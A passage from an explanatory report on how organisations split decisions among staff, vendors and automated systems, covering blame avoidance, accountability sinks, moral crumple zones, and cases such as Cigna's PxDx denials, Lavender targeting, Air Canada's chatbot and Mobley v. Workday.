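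Weaver wrote that politicians can respond by keeping the issue off the agenda, passing the decision to somebody else or finding a scapegoat. They can also give up their own freedom to choose, a strategy he named "stop me before I kill again". Congress did this in the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act of 1985, which set targets for the federal deficit and ordered automatic cuts if Congress missed them, so that no member would have to vote for a particular cut. But Congress could still change the rule, and it revised the targets in 1987. By the counterfactual standard, it was in the same position as the dean who sends a question to a committee.

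Christopher Hood extended the analysis to bureaucracies and companies in *The Blame Game* (2011), which sorts methods of avoiding blame by what the organisation changes. It can change its account of events, for example by calling a wrong denial a technical fault. It can change who does the work, by handing it to a contractor or a partner or by reorganising so often that nobody who made the decision is still in post. It can also change how it decides, and Hood's examples include replacing judgement with a fixed procedure and withdrawing a service that might go wrong.

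Avoiding blame can produce good decisions. The United States had more military bases than it needed in the 1980s, but no member of Congress wanted to close one at home. In 1988 Congress let an independent commission draw up a list of closures that legislators could reject only as a whole. Members could object to losing their local base while letting the closures go ahead. This shielded them from blame, but the commission published its list and reasons, so anyone who disagreed knew who had written it.

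Weaver and Hood argue mainly from cases, where avoiding blame is usually one of several possible motives. A government may, for example, hire a contractor to save money. Experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher give Weaver and Hood's account firmer support, since far more people delegated an unfair choice when they could be punished for making it themselves. The methods Weaver and Hood describe don't require software, but a scoring model makes two of Hood's easier to combine, because a government can buy the model from an outside supplier and apply it as a fixed procedure.

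### Accountability sinks

In 1999 a shipment of 440 ground squirrels arrived at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam without the right papers. Dutch agriculture officials told the airline KLM to send them back or destroy them. When KLM couldn't return them, its staff put them through a shredder. KLM apologised, but it was hard to say who had made the decision, because the officials had applied a rule and the airline's employees had followed an instruction.

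The writer and former bank analyst Dan Davies uses the case in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) to introduce the "accountability sink", a rule or system under which no one who receives a complaint can change the decision. A more familiar example is the airline employee who tells a passenger that the flight is full. The employee didn't set the overbooking policy and can't change it, and the people who set it never hear the passenger's complaint.

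Davies argues that people are accountable for a decision to the extent that they can change it. An accountability sink breaks that connection by keeping information about the harm from reaching anyone with the power to act. It therefore differs from a scapegoat, who takes the blame personally, because a complaint that goes into a sink has no effect on anyone.

An accountability sink can form without anyone intending it. Davies thinks large organisations have to simplify the information that reaches their managers, and that a rule written for ordinary cases can discard the facts that make a case extraordinary. Suppose the loan applicant calls the bank. The call handler sees "debt ratio 65%" and can resubmit the file, but the AI agent then misreads the pay stub again. After three calls, the file has three notes and the loan is still denied, but the bank's manager may see only that staff answered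 every call within two minutes.

By definition, the sink remains until whoever hears the complaint can open the pay stub and reverse the denial, or can reach someone who can. A better apology, a shorter wait or a more detailed letter would not remove it.

### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, set five conditions for agency laundering, in which an organisation uses a system to obscure its own responsibility. They apply these conditions to schools in Houston, where the district used a statistical model called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher contributed to pupils' test scores, then used those estimates in deciding whom to dismiss.

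| Condition | Houston schools |
|---|---|
| The organisation is morally responsible for some area of activity | The district hires, promotes and dismisses teachers |
| It gives another person, process or system a causal part in that area | EVAAS scores contribute to dismissals |
| It presents that process as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability | The district defends EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress |
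| It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself | Attention moves from the district's choice to dismiss people on these scores to the quality of the measurement |
| As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened | Teachers hear that they were ineffective, which the scores may not show |

The third and fifth rows matter most to the argument. EVAAS might measure pupils' progress well and still be a poor guide to how well teachers teach. Rubel and colleagues cite the American Statistical Association, which noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on the scores such models use. A teacher who asks why she lost her job gets an answer about measurement rather than the district's reasons for relying on it.

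The fourth condition is less certain. The district defended its use of EVAAS openly, so teachers knew who had chosen the system, but they couldn't check a score. Each score depended on many others, so correcting one meant recalculating all of them at great cost. That makes Houston at least as good an example of an accountability sink as of laundering.

Two of Uber's practices show that the conditions can exclude a case. Uber's app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, and it also predicts when high demand will raise fares. Both encourage people to keep driving. Rubel and colleagues find no laundering in the reminders, since Uber says openly what they are for. The predictions are different because they help to defeat themselves. If 100 passengers are waiting for 60 drivers, and the app's forecast attracts another 40, the higher fare disappears. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick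 said of surge prices that "the market is setting the price", which leaves out Uber's part in calling the drivers there. (He was speaking about surge pricing in general, so the remark is thin evidence of what Uber told disappointed drivers.)

The definition of agency laundering treats motive unevenly. Rubel and colleagues describe a university department head who wants to abolish a subject and gives the decision to a committee chosen because its members share that view. Another head wants the same result and knows that any committee would vote for it, but appoints one out of respect for democratic government. Both succeed, but only the first launders agency, because the two had different reasons for appointing a committee.

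Yet when they discuss Facebook, whose automated system had offered advertisers a category of self-described "Jew haters", they hold that it doesn't matter whether the company knew of the problem or was negligent. They might reply that Facebook owed an account of its reasons either way. If so, an organisation can launder its agency through carelessness, and meeting all five conditions does not prove deliberate deniability.

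Whether the loan case meets the conditions depends on what the bank tells the applicant. A letter stating that "our objective credit system" found the debt ratio too high would meet them, because it presents the system as reliable and omits the bank's decision to give its approver three minutes. The case would not meet them if the letter explained how the bank reached the figure and offered to check it against the pay stub.

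### Signs of intent

An organisation may split a decision to protect its staff, to prevent errors or to escape blame. The cases suggest that these purposes leave different kinds of evidence.

| | Protecting staff | Preventing error | Escaping blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | People who carry out an openly given order | The person the decision affects | People who chose the policy |
| What the records contain | Who gave the order, but not whose hand carried it out | Who checked what, and what they missed | Little about who gave the order |
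| Who can stop or reverse the decision | A known authority above the staff | Any of the checkers | Nobody whom a complaint reaches |
| Example | Utah's firing squad | Missile crews' keys | The Castro plots |

Utah's protocol fits the first column fairly well. Its execution manual, published by the Utah Department of Corrections (2010), protects the executioners' identities but provides for documentation, review and audit, and requires written approval for any departure from the procedure. The blank conceals only which officer fired it, and the judge's warrant remains on the public record. Missouri's machine went further by discarding the record of which operator's action had taken effect, but it concealed nothing else.

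It is harder to tell who gains than the table implies. Protecting the staff who carry out a policy also helps the people who chose it, who might otherwise struggle to find anyone willing to carry it out. Bandura quotes a retiring warden who thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to perform them. A bank that takes approvers' names off its denial letters spares them abuse from angry applicants, and may also find it easier to hire people to sign 160 files a day.

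Missing records are a more useful sign, provided one asks which are missing, because evidence of intent has to be something that carelessness would seldom produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of banks with badly run pipelines want deniability and the rest are only careless. If 80% of the evasive banks keep no logs of what their agents read, but so do 60% of the careless ones, then finding no logs raises the chance of bad intent only from 10% to about 13%. Now suppose a bank keeps logs of its profitable loans for years but deletes those of disputed denials within a week. If 40% of evasive banks would do that and only 5% of careless ones, finding this pattern raises the chance from 10% to about 47%.

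An outsider can test reversal without access to anyone's files by submitting a complaint about an obvious error and seeing whether it reaches a person with the power to correct it. A failure would reveal a sink, but not whether anybody wanted one. The bank's response to the discovery is better evidence of that. Letting call handlers send disputed incomes to an employee who can open the pay stub would cost little, so a bank that was merely disorganised would have no reason to refuse. A refusal would therefore suggest that the bank values the sink, and the bank would probably have to give someone its reason in writing.

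## What workers, developers and records show about deployed AI systems

People who work with deployed AI face pressures that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, such as an upset customer or a monthly scorecard. Researchers have interviewed some of these people, and journalists and lawyers have obtained internal records from a few organisations.

### Bank staff who explain decisions they did not make

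In some US banks, software decides on loans and staff tell customers the result. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers, five of whom were bankers, loan officers or branch managers. One banker said that when the system turns customers down, they ask her why. A loan officer had two customers who were friends with very similar finances. The system approved one and denied the other, and all he could say was "I don't know man, I'm sorry."

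Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". They use "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the arrangement in which a worker must answer for an outcome even though some or all of the authority to decide it has moved to the system. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result.

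Workers in other fields had more authority, at least formally. A radiologist said that doctors still "make the final call" and that the AI stays in the background. A recruiting director could also reject the AI's recommendation, but said that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". The human approver in the invented loan case has the radiologist's formal authority but probably works under conditions more like the recruiting director's. The approver can sign the agent's draft without explanation, but overruling it takes time and may require one.

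These interviews show that people can lose control over a decision and still have to answer for it. Lee and colleagues didn't interview the people who chose the systems, so the study can't explain why any bank arranged things that way. Nearly all the workers in each role came from one sector, so some of the differences may be between banking and medicine rather than between kinds of AI.

### Hiding the machine and hiding behind it

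Loan consultants at a large German bank did not blame their AI tool when it rejected a loan, even though they could not overrule it. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) draws on about 31 days of observation at the bank between 2019 and 2025, and on interviews and conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers. The bank had handed its loan decisions to the predictive tool in 2017. Consultants entered the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". If the tool rejected the loan, it also produced a page of reasons.

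Many consultants kept that page from the customer, for instance by not turning the screen round, and gave reasons of their own. When the tool's reasons made no sense to them, they made up plausible ones, such as a new income threshold due to inflation. "How should the customer know?" one asked. In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a customer's credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about.

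The consultants feared becoming redundant, because customers who learned that the tool made the decisions might apply online instead. So the consultants claimed more responsibility for the decisions than they had, which is nearly the reverse of agency laundering. Customers were no better off, because they couldn't correct the real mistake if they were given an invented reason. Dissatisfied customers rarely argued and tended to try another bank, so the consultants got little feedback and had no reason to change.

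Recruiters at a consumer goods company, whom Mayer and colleagues also studied, were open about using an AI tool. Senior managers had often dismissed the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters presented the tool's personality scores as "data-driven facts". Mayer and colleagues attribute whether staff hid or showed their tools to whether clients already respected their expertise. At a third company, seed sorters at first hid their tool's results. But the supply managers they dealt with every week complained that explanations such as "colour" were too vague, so the sorters studied the tool's images until they could explain what the patterns meant.

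The three workplaces differed in many other ways, so the explanation is tentative. Still, what staff tell an applicant is clearly a poor guide to who made the decision. A bank that wants honest explanations from its approvers could let them hear what happened to the people they turned down, since the seed sorters improved only after hearing complaints.

### Developers and the next person in the chain

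The vendor's engineers are further from the applicant than anyone at the bank. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

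The reasons varied with their place in the chain. One person who worked on general tools compared the job to making equipment that makes pipe, which a customer later turns into gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components said his team didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, and that "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. A team leader at a company building virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

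Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the others. Programmers have done this since the 1970s because it makes large systems manageable. Widder and Nafus argue that it also teaches them not to feel responsible for what happens outside their module. Employers reinforce the habit when they allow no time for anything else. One engineer said that nobody had told him to worry about responsible AI and that he had no time for it in a normal week.

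Little of this looks like deliberate deniability. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, not making an excuse. Some interviewees wanted to know more about how customers used their work. One said he would "really like to be informed" where his software ended up and for what purpose.

Developers could also start to feel responsible again when they learned about the people affected. A client asked one team to track the movements of garment workers. A team member watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. The team gave the project a low priority until the client withdrew. Another developer found it hard to dismiss the military uses of AI when acquaintances asked whether his work got people killed by drones.

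These are single anecdotes from people who agreed to discuss ethics with researchers, so they can't show how common such reactions are. Still, they suggest that a vendor could try having its engineers read a few denied applications each month, including the pay stubs. The engineers might then start to see a wrong denial as partly their concern.

### The moral crumple zone

Distant developers can overlook their part in a harm, while the person nearest to it may get too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at its operator's expense.

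One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed. Without reliable readings, the flight computer gave the pilots primary control and withdrew the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it.

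The design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

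French investigators listed the feedback from the plane's systems, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors on this model, but had not yet replaced those on this plane. Elish objects that the pilots were blamed out of proportion to their control, though she doesn't argue that they did everything right.

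Certification rules encourage this result. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, then, only the pilot can have failed. A bank might similarly classify its AI agent as working correctly whenever an approver had a chance to review the draft, and every wrong denial would then count as the approver's error.

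The companies eventually received some of the blame for this accident too. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that the companies' negligence caused the crash, but an appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter in May 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), each received the maximum fine of €225,000, a few minutes' revenue, and both said they would appeal. The president of the victims' association said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots.

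That took 17 years and a two-year search of the ocean floor for the flight recorders. Nobody would investigate a wrong loan denial as thoroughly, so the approver would be more likely to remain the only person blamed.

Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had traced them to the software. Elish infers that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident becomes news before anyone has examined the system. She also says a moral crumple zone can form accidentally or intentionally, so finding one is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

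### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

The best-documented approval times come from health insurance. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by the US insurer Cigna. Software checks each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who rejects it in a batch with others. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

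At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At the three minutes per file that the invented bank allows, they would take 15,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Such figures show that the approval was a ritual in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense, but overload was not the cause. According to former employees, the doctors using PxDx never saw patients' records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Reviewing each one would have meant hiring many more doctors, which he considered inefficient.

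Cigna (2023) responded that PxDx is code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and that it speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. Cigna says the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra if a claim is rejected. On a page about the process, Cigna adds that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and that its denials are less than 1% of all claims.

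These figures are compatible with the original report. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims reviewed, the system handled about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them. That would make it mostly a fast way to pay bills, as Cigna says, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a doctor signed each of the 300,000 denials without reading the file. Whether the software counts as an algorithm matters little to that complaint, though it does make the case better evidence about layered pipelines in general than about modern AI.

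Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), their lawyers accuse Cigna's doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal law. By then the judge had dismissed part of the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that PxDx had denied their claims. Patients can find it hard to know which process denied their claims. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own denied claim opens the ProPublica report, had never heard of PxDx when his bill arrived.

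A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers had also begun questioning its staff under oath, and were coordinating this with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. Both sides proposed a schedule in which arguments over whether the California case can proceed as a class action would continue until March 2027. The court has not decided whether signing denials in this way was lawful.

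### What Cigna's documents say about intent

The leaked documents are good evidence that Cigna wanted to save money and knew that patients would dislike the result. In 2014 officials considered adding a nerve test to the list. In a presentation, Cigna estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. It also acknowledged "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

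Evidence that Cigna wanted deniability is weaker. Its managers kept monthly scorecards of how many denials each doctor had signed, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to conceal the practice. A former official who helped conceive the system said his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", so they asked the legal department, which approved it. This shows they knew of a legal risk, but careful managers would also have asked for advice.

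The doctor's signature is harder to explain. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. A signature from a doctor who hasn't opened the file adds no medical judgement, but it makes the denial look as though it rests on one. Cigna may have wanted that appearance, or it may have chosen the cheapest way to meet a rule it considered a formality. The review time of 1.2 seconds is consistent with either motive.

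Signing the denials also exposed the doctors. The doctor who signed the letter refusing to pay for van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. ProPublica printed her name, but it also named Muney and described his role, so readers could see who had designed the process.

Complaints could reach someone able to reverse a denial, but slowly. Another Cigna doctor rejected van Terheyden's appeal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though only a test could have revealed one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the blood test. For a patient with a smaller bill and no medical training, the process might work much like an accountability sink.

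Debby Day, a doctor who had worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years, did the company's more careful reviews, of individual cases that nurses had flagged. In an article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' organisation, she said that the files increasingly contained errors that could lead to wrongful denials, and that her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she told ProPublica. This is one employee's account of a dispute with her employer, but it matches the invented approver's dilemma almost exactly.

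### UnitedHealth and a forecast that staff were told to match

The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. For a 20-day stay, that is about five hours. Such a target leaves almost no room for anyone's judgement unless long and short stays offset one another.

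Families of two patients who had died sued the same month, alleging that nH Predict had a 90% error rate because about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That figure covers only appealed denials, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%, though a reversal rate that high should worry any insurer.

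UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but serves as a guide to help staff and families plan care. It said its doctors make the decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue two, including breach of contract. That case depends partly on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

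The target is the most informative evidence about intent, because managers had no obvious reason to measure staff by how closely they followed the forecast if it was only a guide. Telling patients that doctors decide while grading employees on their agreement with software gives a company deniability. Managers might still have believed the forecasts were accurate and longer stays were wasteful.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of its reviews. The insurance broker NFP says the subcommittee found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials. Automation and denials did rise together, but other policies changed in the same years. The subcommittee also found that a working group at the company had explored using machine learning to predict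 which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its weakest denials early, or to identify denials that were unlikely to be appealed or overturned, so what UnitedHealth did with the idea would be better evidence of its motives than the idea itself.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and described himself as a "stamp of approval".

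The officers said that the army had first examined a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time. After that, it let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why each person was listed. A sample can show how accurate a system is, but not which of the remaining names are wrong. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants by the army's own definition. Confirming that a target was male would catch only the errors that involved a woman.

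The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Like Cigna, the army disputed what kind of software it was using, but the more important disagreement is over whether analysts did this verification.

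Both accounts could be partly true. The army may have had a written rule requiring independent verification, while commanders let officers rely on the 20-second check. In that case the rule would protect the commanders, who could say that any officer who skipped the verification had disobeyed, and the officer would be the moral crumple zone. But the officers also said they were short of time and constantly pressed for more targets, which would explain the short checks even if nobody wanted deniability.

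One officer, who had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 2023, said that the machine did the work "coldly", which "made it easier". This fits Bandura's account of displacement of responsibility better than anything the bank staff said. It is also rare for someone who approved AI outputs to describe the effect on himself, though former officers may have reasons to emphasise the machine's role.

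The 20-second figure is weaker evidence than Cigna's 1.2 seconds because it comes from one person's memory of his own work rather than a log, and other officers may have taken longer. Unlike a patient or a loan applicant, the person on the list had no way to appeal, so any correction had to happen during the check.

### US strikes on Iran

The United States used AI to help plan its strikes in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The Washington Post reported in March that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that included Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

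That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but it can't be compared with the figures for Cigna or Lavender as a measure of approval time, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had probably studied some of the targets for years. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. His statement gives no detail on how much time or information those people have.

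On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The New York Times then reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. The school stood beside a naval base and had once been part of it. Officers had prepared the coordinates from outdated data supplied by another agency.

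The reported findings did not identify AI as the cause, so the strike is not evidence that AI selected the school. It does show how an error passes through a layered pipeline. One organisation kept the data, another turned it into coordinates and a third group carried out the strike. The invented bank's ratio agent similarly passed on an error when it divided correctly by the wrong income. Faster tools would make such an error more dangerous if they left less time to compare old records with recent images.

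Nothing reported about Minab suggests that anyone wanted the data to be out of date. The first denial is also weak evidence of a plan, because governments often deny responsibility before they know what happened. The military's own inquiry contradicted the president within days, which is hard to reconcile with an arrangement designed to hide responsibility.

### The documents that would show intent

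Interviews can establish what people did and how they understood it. The German consultants, for example, are unlikely to have written down that they were inventing reasons for denials. But staff seldom know why executives chose a system. Leaked documents are better evidence of what managers knew, though readers see only what a source chose to pass on. Court filings need more care because a complaint contains one side's allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce records and make its officials testify under oath.

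| Case | Records to look for | What would point to deliberate deniability |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | The legal department's advice, and early proposals for PxDx | Officials kept the doctors' signatures so that a software match would pass for a medical judgement |
| UnitedHealth | Instructions and disciplinary files on departures from the forecast | Managers punished departures while preparing statements that the forecast was only a guide |
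| Lavender | Approval logs, the order permitting its use, and reports of known errors | Commanders kept the verification rule for outsiders and told officers to ignore it |
| Iran | Logs of what each tool suggested, who accepted it and how old the data was | Officials chose not to record the AI's part, or removed it from the record |

Some of these records may never become public. Courts usually protect a company's communications with its lawyers, and armies classify their targeting files. As in the Castro plots, the most revealing instructions may never have been written down.

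Records of rejected alternatives might be easier to obtain. Someone at Cigna may have proposed showing doctors a page from each file, or having them read a random sample of denials. If managers refused, their reasons could show whether they were probably trying to save money or choosing not to learn of mistakes that the company would have to correct.

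## Laws and oversight rules meant to keep someone responsible

A court can make an organisation pay for harm caused by a decision it divided among several people or systems, without finding out why it divided the decision. The injured person usually has to prove that someone owed a duty, broke it and caused a loss, which seldom requires evidence of motive. Courts dealt with divided work long before AI, so most of the rules they now apply to software were first developed for cases involving employees, contractors and business partners.

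### Older rules for divided work

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a court found that the human approver had wronged the applicant through carelessness, the bank would owe the compensation, though jurisdictions differ on whether carelessly handling a loan application is a legal wrong. US employment law protects staff further. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* that individual supervisors are not liable under the main discrimination statutes, reasoning that a company that has to pay will soon correct its employees. The organisation can therefore be liable while the public blames an employee in the moral crumple zone.

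The rule is weaker between organisations, because a company generally isn't liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, explains that courts decide who counts as one by looking at how far the company has a right to control the work, whatever the contract calls the supplier. The right counts even if the company rarely uses it. A company that buys screening software usually can't inspect the rules inside it, but it can audit the results, override them or switch the software off. Chang argues that this is enough control to make the supplier its agent.

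Several parties can also be liable for the same harm. Suppose the wrong denial costs the applicant $10,000, and a court finds the bank 70% at fault and the vendor 30%. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full $10,000 from either of them, and whoever pays can recover the other's share. If each owes only its own share, the applicant has to collect $3,000 from the vendor and loses it if the vendor is bankrupt. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses, but limits each party to its own share for harms such as emotional distress.

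Joint liability can apply even when nobody knows who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show he hadn't done it. Under this rule, uncertainty like that created by a blank round in a firing squad wouldn't protect two parties who had both been careless.

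Some laws apply only to people who knew a particular fact, which gives people a reason not to find out. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat someone who avoided learning a fact as having known it. The US Supreme Court's test, from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requires that the defendant believed the fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. He found no problem, but the Court still treated the company as knowing that it was infringing a patent.

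A bank manager who suspects that many denials are wrong and cancels the monthly error report because "it only creates a record" could meet this test. A manager who never thought to ask for a report would not, because the Court held that carelessness and even recklessness are not enough. The doctrine therefore covers some deliberate deniability but does not cover most disorganisation.

Splitting work can also mean that no single employee knows enough to be at fault. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. By that reasoning, the invented bank knows that its agent misreads fortnightly pay and that approvers have three minutes per file, even if only the technology team knows the first fact and only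 the manager knows the second. Other courts have been reluctant to use this method to prove intent, since combining what several innocent employees knew doesn't show that any of them intended wrongdoing.

### An airline that blamed its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

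In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

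The principle is older than chatbots. In a commentary on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) cites a 1972 US case in which an insurer had to honour a policy renewal issued by its computer. He adds that Air Canada's chatbot reportedly didn't use AI, and that the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. *Moffatt* clearly illustrates an established rule, but it involved only one company, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how to treat a company that supplies decision software to others.

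### A vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by the US company Workday. Every employer turned him down, one of them less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against Black, older and disabled applicants. Workday replied that the discrimination laws didn't cover software vendors.

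The federal employment discrimination statutes at issue in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that a company could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated the rejection of applicants to it, whether the company used people or software. Otherwise, she reasoned, a contractor that discriminated could escape liability by selling its method as software instead of applying it by hand.

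Lin tested Workday's position by imagining a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, while the employers using it don't know. Those employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. This would leave a responsibility gap in law, because one party has the knowledge and another makes the formal decision. Lin concluded that Congress had closed this gap by including agents in the definition of "employer".

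The order decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a case. Lin dismissed his intentional discrimination claims but kept his disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. Chang argues that the ruling should cover vendors whose software significantly influences the decision, but not a company that merely stores applications. On that view, a vendor that scores loan applicants takes part in the decision. But lending law has its own definition of a creditor, so *Mobley* wouldn't settle the question for the invented bank's vendor.

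In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) calls the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. The law firm Duane Morris reports that in a later ruling on Mobley's third amended complaint, the court again denied most of Workday's motion to dismiss.

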